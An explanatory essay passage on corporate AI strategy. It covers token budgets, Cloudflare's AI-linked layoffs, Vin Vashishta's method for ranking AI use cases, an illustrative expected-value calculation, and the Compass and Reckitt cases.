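Companies can also cut token budgets too far. The Algorithmic Bridge criticizes firms that first encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, then set budgets so low that employees could do little of interest. *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?* similarly argues that heavier use tends to go with more useful work, but that contests to use the most tokens are wasteful. It also notes that token sellers profit from encouraging greater use.

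GitHub's rewrite shows why a flat cap on each engineer's AI spending works poorly. The project's AI bill averaged about $34,000 a month, or 23 times the $1,500 Uber allows one engineer. At $100 an hour, an engineer who spends the full $1,500 needs to save 15 hours a month to justify it. Some engineers will save far more and others nothing, so a company would do better to set the budget by project.

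### Cloudflare's job cuts

A company can also turn saved time into money by employing fewer people. In a May 2026 post about layoffs at Cloudflare and Meta, listed by Reletter, Vashishta wrote that too many people were focused on agents replacing workers and that this "is not what is happening". He linked the layoffs to what agents were starting to scale inside companies. According to the title of a post he published four days later, agents were replacing "The Work That Used To Get You Promoted" first. The two views are consistent if agents replace tasks and companies then reorganize the jobs, though some employees may still lose their jobs in the reorganization.

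Cloudflare is a difficult case for Vashishta. In an email to staff published as *Building for the future*, its founders Prince and Zatlyn announced more than 1,100 job cuts. They said the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months, and that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise". Investors can learn more about the company's costs than its return from that rise, because usage measures how much AI the company consumed.

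Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, later said that most of the people who left were "measurers", meaning middle managers and staff in areas such as finance, legal and internal auditing. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) reported his view that AI could now measure an organization in more detail than the best employees could. Prince kept the engineers and salespeople, and said Cloudflare had a record number of open positions. He seems to believe that AI replaced the measurers and made it worth hiring more engineers and salespeople.

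Hiring data fits that account to some extent. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026), LinkedIn data gathered by the bank BNP Paribas showed the number of engineers rising from 1,308 to 1,894 in the weeks after the cuts. The increase of 586 is a little over half the number of jobs lost. But people update their own LinkedIn profiles, and such a large rise in a few weeks may include changes of job title.

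AI may also have been a convenient explanation for the cuts. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* points to Cloudflare's operating loss, shrinking margins and high infrastructure costs, and suggests the cuts were an ordinary efficiency programme after heavy hiring. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Angelo quotes, said that large companies were overstaffed and now had AI as a "silver bullet excuse". Prince denies that financial pressure caused the cuts, and told the Wall Street Journal that such cuts would probably become the norm within a year, as Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’* reported.

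Some evidence supports Vashishta's preference for expanding what workers can do. In *Why tech companies jumped the gun on AI layoffs*, Hiner described research by the consulting firm PwC which found that companies that trained their workers had bigger returns than those that rushed to automate jobs. But successful companies can afford more training, so the higher returns may have come first.

Most of Cloudflare's savings on salaries will come in 2027, because it gave departing employees the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of 2026. By then it should be clearer whether AI can do the finance, legal and auditing work, or whether Cloudflare has to hire people for it again.

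## How he tells executives to choose and order use cases

GitHub's rewrite was worth doing because agents could do the job and engineers could check it. Most companies have a long list of possible projects and don't know which ones meet both conditions. Vashishta has a procedure for choosing among them, much of which he explained on *DataFramed* in May 2024. He applies it to *use cases*, which are specific jobs that a system is meant to do in a specific workflow, such as sorting incoming invoices by urgency.

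### From a business problem to a roadmap

Vashishta tells executives to start with a business problem. In the AtScale podcast episode *Data Strategy, Data Monetization, and More with Vin Vashishta*, he told companies to "get technology out of the driver's seat", though he said that as a technologist he would be the natural person to argue the opposite. A business problem is something like "We pay so many invoices late that we lose our discounts", which a simple rule in the accounting software might fix, rather than "We need an AI agent". Kayla Doan, a part-time head of product for several companies, holds a similar view. Fortune (2026) reported her estimate that going ahead was the wrong call in half the situations where companies considered generative AI.

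The next step is to collect opportunities from leaders and from staff, which Vashishta calls "top-down" and "bottom-up" discovery in his 2023 book. For example, a finance director knows that late payments are expensive, but a clerk may be the only one who knows that a third of invoices arrive without an order number. Vashishta also jokes in the book about the presentations companies use to sell AI, in which the first slide covers AI's potential, the second is blank, and the third shows huge numbers under the word "Profit". He offers the book as the missing second slide.

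He then wants an estimate of the revenue or savings from each opportunity before any work starts. From the ones that look worthwhile, he keeps those the company can deliver in about six weeks with its existing data, infrastructure and people. He wants the company to deliver something every quarter, because he has seen projects with nothing to show lose their budgets. Six weeks of building also leaves about half the quarter to get staff to use the result.

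The six-week test can rule out use cases that people ask for. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes a ranking of generative AI use cases at a company that runs a distribution network. Staff often asked for forecasting, but budgeting and forecasting came fifth because the company had no usable combined historical data. Reporting and document search came first and second because they used existing documents and employees would review the results. Predictive maintenance needed similar data to forecasting and would have failed a strict version of Vashishta's test, but it came third because network failures are so costly.

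Finally, he connects the quick wins through a roadmap, so that each project produces something a later one can use. Without the roadmap, a company could deliver a small success every quarter for years and never build anything larger.

### The strategist and the product manager

Vashishta told The Data Engineering Show that companies expect their data teams to solve cultural and strategic problems as well as technical ones. He thinks this calls for new roles, which he first filled himself and now trains others to fill. The AI strategist works with leaders to find opportunities, estimate their value and choose the ones that fit the business. The AI product manager then turns each opportunity into something a technical team can build. In the invoice example, the strategist would work out what late payments cost, and the product manager would find out which invoices cause the trouble, how accurate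 the system has to be and who will handle the exceptions.

In the chapter list of DataTalks.Club's *Monetize Machine Learning*, an interview with Vashishta, product managers also handle feasibility studies and "gated decisions", fixed points at which a company decides whether to keep paying for a project. The measures it lists for a finished product include how much people use it, how long their tasks take and how good their decisions are. On The Data Engineering Show, he said companies should treat internal tools as if they were for customers. Employees can still go back to their spreadsheets, even though they can't take their business elsewhere.

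Two specialists can't make every decision about AI in a large company, so Vashishta wants a *data and AI strategy*, by which he means a document that staff at any level can use to decide when and why to use data or AI. A rule such as "Use a model only where a clerk can check its answer in under a minute" would help an accounts manager choose between two products without asking anyone, whereas "We will become an AI-first company" would not.

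Vashishta sells courses for both roles. The work does need doing, but in a small firm one capable manager could probably do both jobs.

### What an agent can, can't and shouldn't do

In a May 2026 post listed by Reletter, Vashishta described an exercise he runs before starting any agent project. He and the client list the tasks in one of the company's workflows and sort them into those an agent can do, can't do and shouldn't do.

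An agent processing invoices can read the supplier's name and match the amount to an order. It has no way to detect that two managers settled a dispute with the supplier by phone. It shouldn't change a supplier's bank details based on an email, even if it would usually get this right, because a single fraudulent request could cost more than the agent saves in a year. Better models will let agents do more, but they won't necessarily change what agents shouldn't do, which depends on who would bear the loss from a mistake.

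A company can also shorten the "can't" list by supplying missing information. In *Local AI* (2026), Vashishta describes demonstrating this at seminars for executives by asking for a prompt that has disappointed them and breaking it down into the skills and context it requires. His own example is a request for a LinkedIn post, in his voice, to market his certification course. He says that even the leading models of June 2026 couldn't do this well unaided, because the one-line request leaves out a complicated workflow that an experienced marketer would already know.

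The exercise depends on an accurate map of the workflow, and Vashishta has explained why such maps are unreliable. In *Process Reengineering For Agents & AI Platforms* (2025), he wrote that experts leave out steps they take for granted, and that some people deliberately mislead whoever is mapping their work to protect their position. An employee who fears losing her job to an agent has a strong reason to put more of her tasks on the "shouldn't" list. A company can check the map by running the agent in *shadow*, alongside the staff but without acting on its output. If the agent and an employee disagree, one of them may be using information missing from the map.

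### A worked ranking

Suppose a company is considering three projects. The first sorts incoming invoices and sends each to the right person. The second is a new data product, a price-comparison service that the company would sell to other buyers. The third is a chatbot that one of its executives is keen on. If a project returns R when it works, has a probability p of working and costs C, then:

Expected net gain = p·R − C

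All the figures below are invented.

| Project | Return if it works | Chance of working | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice triage | $600,000 | 70% | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| New data product | $4,000,000 | 25% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Executive's chatbot | $300,000 | 30% | $250,000 | −$160,000 |

The company should reject the chatbot, no matter how senior its supporter is. Triage ranks above the data product, even though the data product could bring in more than six times as much.

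The two good projects may also be connected. Sorting invoices could give the company the clean record of supplier prices that the price-comparison service needs. If that record raises the service's chance of working from 25% to 40%, its expected net gain rises from $200,000 to $800,000. Vashishta argues for linking quick wins because of gains like this.

The link also makes triage more valuable. If only a working triage system supplies the data, the 70% chance of the extra $600,000 adds an expected $420,000 to triage's own $270,000. An equally profitable project that produced no useful data would be a much worse place to start.

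### When the estimates are guesses

The ranking depends on numbers that nobody can know in advance. Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, describe this problem as a catch-22 in which a team can't estimate the ROI until it knows whether the project will work, and can't find that out without building it. Their solution is to separately rate the project's value if it succeeds, its likelihood of success and the investment it needs, each on a scale from low to very high.

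A project is likely to succeed only if people will use it, engineers can build it, the right data exist and a model can be accurate enough. Provost and Ipeirotis cap a project's overall rating at the rating of the weakest of these four conditions. A champion who feels "about 70% sure" of each may still be far too optimistic about the project, because if the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be only 24%.

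The two men are professors at New York University who worked at the property brokerage Compass from 2019 to 2022 and helped to choose its AI projects. One candidate project identified which of an estate agent's contacts were most likely to sell their homes. The professors assumed that it would bring each of about 20,000 agents one extra sale a year, worth about $25,000 in commission, or $500 million in total. Another project, which predicted how long a home would take to sell at a given asking price, came to about $90 million even on generous assumptions.

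Compass built the first tool and reported in early 2022 that it was bringing in nine-figure annual commission revenue, before deducting the agents' portion. The original estimate could have been several times too high and still have put the right project first. Compass could also check whether the tool had caused the extra sales. The tool gave agents only a couple of names a day, so some likely sellers listed their homes before it had named them. Provost and Ipeirotis compared Compass's share of those sales with its share of sales by contacts the tool had already recommended.

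The asking-price tool shows how a company can misjudge whether it has the right data. Compass had plenty of records of past sales, but it couldn't tell from them how long the same house would have taken to sell at a different price. Sellers ask more for better houses, so price and quality change together. Someone applying Vashishta's test could have seen a large database and wrongly concluded that Compass already had the data it needed.

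Provost and Ipeirotis describe decisions they took part in at one company, and they don't present the case as a test of whether their method predicts success. The case does suggest that rough estimates are good enough when projects are far apart in estimated value. In the invented example, triage would break even with a 25% chance of working, so the company's 70% estimate could be far too high and triage would still not lose money on average. The data product needs a 20% chance to break even and has an estimated 25%, which leaves almost no room for error.

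For such an uncertain project, a feasibility study may be worth more than a better guess. If a $100,000 study could show for certain whether the data product would work, the company would spend the $800,000 only in the 25% of cases where the product would succeed. The expected net gain would be $700,000, compared with $200,000 for going ahead without the study. No real study is that reliable, but the calculation shows why Vashishta has product managers run feasibility studies.

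The people who supply the numbers also want funding for their projects. Provost and Ipeirotis recommend that people from several departments rate each project independently, and that no project get a high rating for likelihood of success without evidence such as a pilot or a similar system already in use. Without these checks, the executive with the chatbot could turn its expected loss into a small gain just by claiming an 85% chance of success.

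### Settling compliance and risk first

Tiffany Perkins-Munn, a data and analytics executive at JPMorgan Chase, appeared with Vashishta on *DataFramed* and argued for settling compliance and risk first. That order makes sense for a bank, because if a regulator objects to a finished system, the bank loses the money spent building it and may also have to answer for what the system did while running.

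The invoice example has this problem too. Contracts with suppliers may forbid the company to share their prices, in which case it can't sell the price-comparison service. A lawyer could check this in a few days, before the company spends $800,000. Triage could also leak bank details. If there were a 2% chance of a leak that cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $100,000, more than a third of the project's net gain.

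Perkins-Munn's order would be too slow if a company required a full legal review of every idea staff suggested. With Vashishta's "shouldn't" list, the company can do some of that review early, as long as someone from legal or compliance helps him and the client draw it up.

### What a six-week limit leaves out

The six-week test favours small projects, but Vashishta ranks new revenue from a company's own data as the most valuable return. A new product usually takes longer than six weeks to build, price and sell. Compass could start work on its tool for finding likely sellers with existing data and staff, but the tool was a substantial job that the company planned in mid-2019 for the following year. A strict six-week limit would probably have excluded it, even though it was the most successful project on Compass's list.

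Gartner's *7 Steps to Prioritize AI Projects for Near-Term Financial Impact* tells companies to strike out projects that are hard to carry out, while admitting that they "may be valuable". That is sensible for a company that needs results this year, but a company that followed the rule every year would never start anything difficult.

Vashishta's roadmap is a partial answer, since several six-week projects can add up to a large one. It works when each piece is useful by itself, as invoice triage is. Some projects don't divide that way. For example, if a company needs two years of sensor readings to predict breakdowns, after six weeks it will have sensors but no useful predictions.

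Provost and Ipeirotis suggest funding a mix of quick wins and larger bets, and paying for the larger bets in stages. This seems better than applying one time limit to every project. A company could use Vashishta's test for most of its projects and set aside money for one or two that fail it, deciding at each stage whether to continue.

### Reckitt and the case for going deep

A more fundamental objection is that a company shouldn't choose use cases one at a time. In *Stop Running So Many AI Pilots* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025), Challagalla, Khan and Beaulieu recommend going "deep and narrow", meaning redesigning one department or process from end to end. They argue that if only 5% to 10% of a department's tasks use AI, its managers have little reason to rethink how it works. Competitors can also easily copy scattered time savings.

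Their main example is Reckitt, which makes Lysol and Mucinex. In late 2023 its managers had possible uses across the business, many of which promised an immediate return. They concentrated on marketing, where tasks shared the same data and the result of one fed into the next. Reckitt began with five pilots meant to show quick savings, including one that cut the time needed to analyse a media campaign from days to hours. It then surveyed and interviewed its more than 2,000 marketers and identified 300 tasks. The company picked about 100 of them, using estimates of how far AI could automate each task and how much time it took.

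Reckitt says it now develops product concepts up to 60% faster and some marketing processes are at least 30% more efficient. These are the company's own figures, and Fabrice Beaulieu used to be its marketing chief. The figures also measure speed, so they don't show whether the concepts became products that sold. Challagalla and colleagues cite research by the consulting firm BCG, which found that companies with a few deep priorities earned twice the ROI of others. But a company that can agree on a few priorities may simply be better managed.

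Reckitt did much of what Vashishta recommends. It started with quick wins, used them to gain executives' support, mapped the work task by task and only then turned to growth. But Challagalla and colleagues think demanding a concrete return from every use case is a mistake, because some returns take longer to appear. Reckitt also did work that a six-week test would have excluded. According to PYMNTS's *Mucinex and Lysol Turn Gen AI Into a Daily Decision Tool*, it rebuilt its data infrastructure instead of running isolated pilots.

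Vashishta had written about large redesigns in July 2025, a few months before the article. He said his firm had been redesigning clients' processes for ten years and that agents made redesign unavoidable. But he warned that any "heavy, disruptive, Big Bang" method would fail, because a business has to keep running while it changes. In his account, managers stop answering meeting requests, slow the work down, and eventually declare success to end it. He prefers to change processes continuously as new technology arrives.

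Reckitt limited the danger he describes by confining the upheaval to one department and showing results there first. That suits a consumer goods company, whose profits depend heavily on marketing. A company whose problems are spread across many departments would find it harder to choose where to concentrate, and would lose more by choosing wrongly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends a middle course of three to five high-impact projects at a time. It cites Eaton, which replaced dozens of disconnected pilots with a handful of projects held to measurable outcomes.
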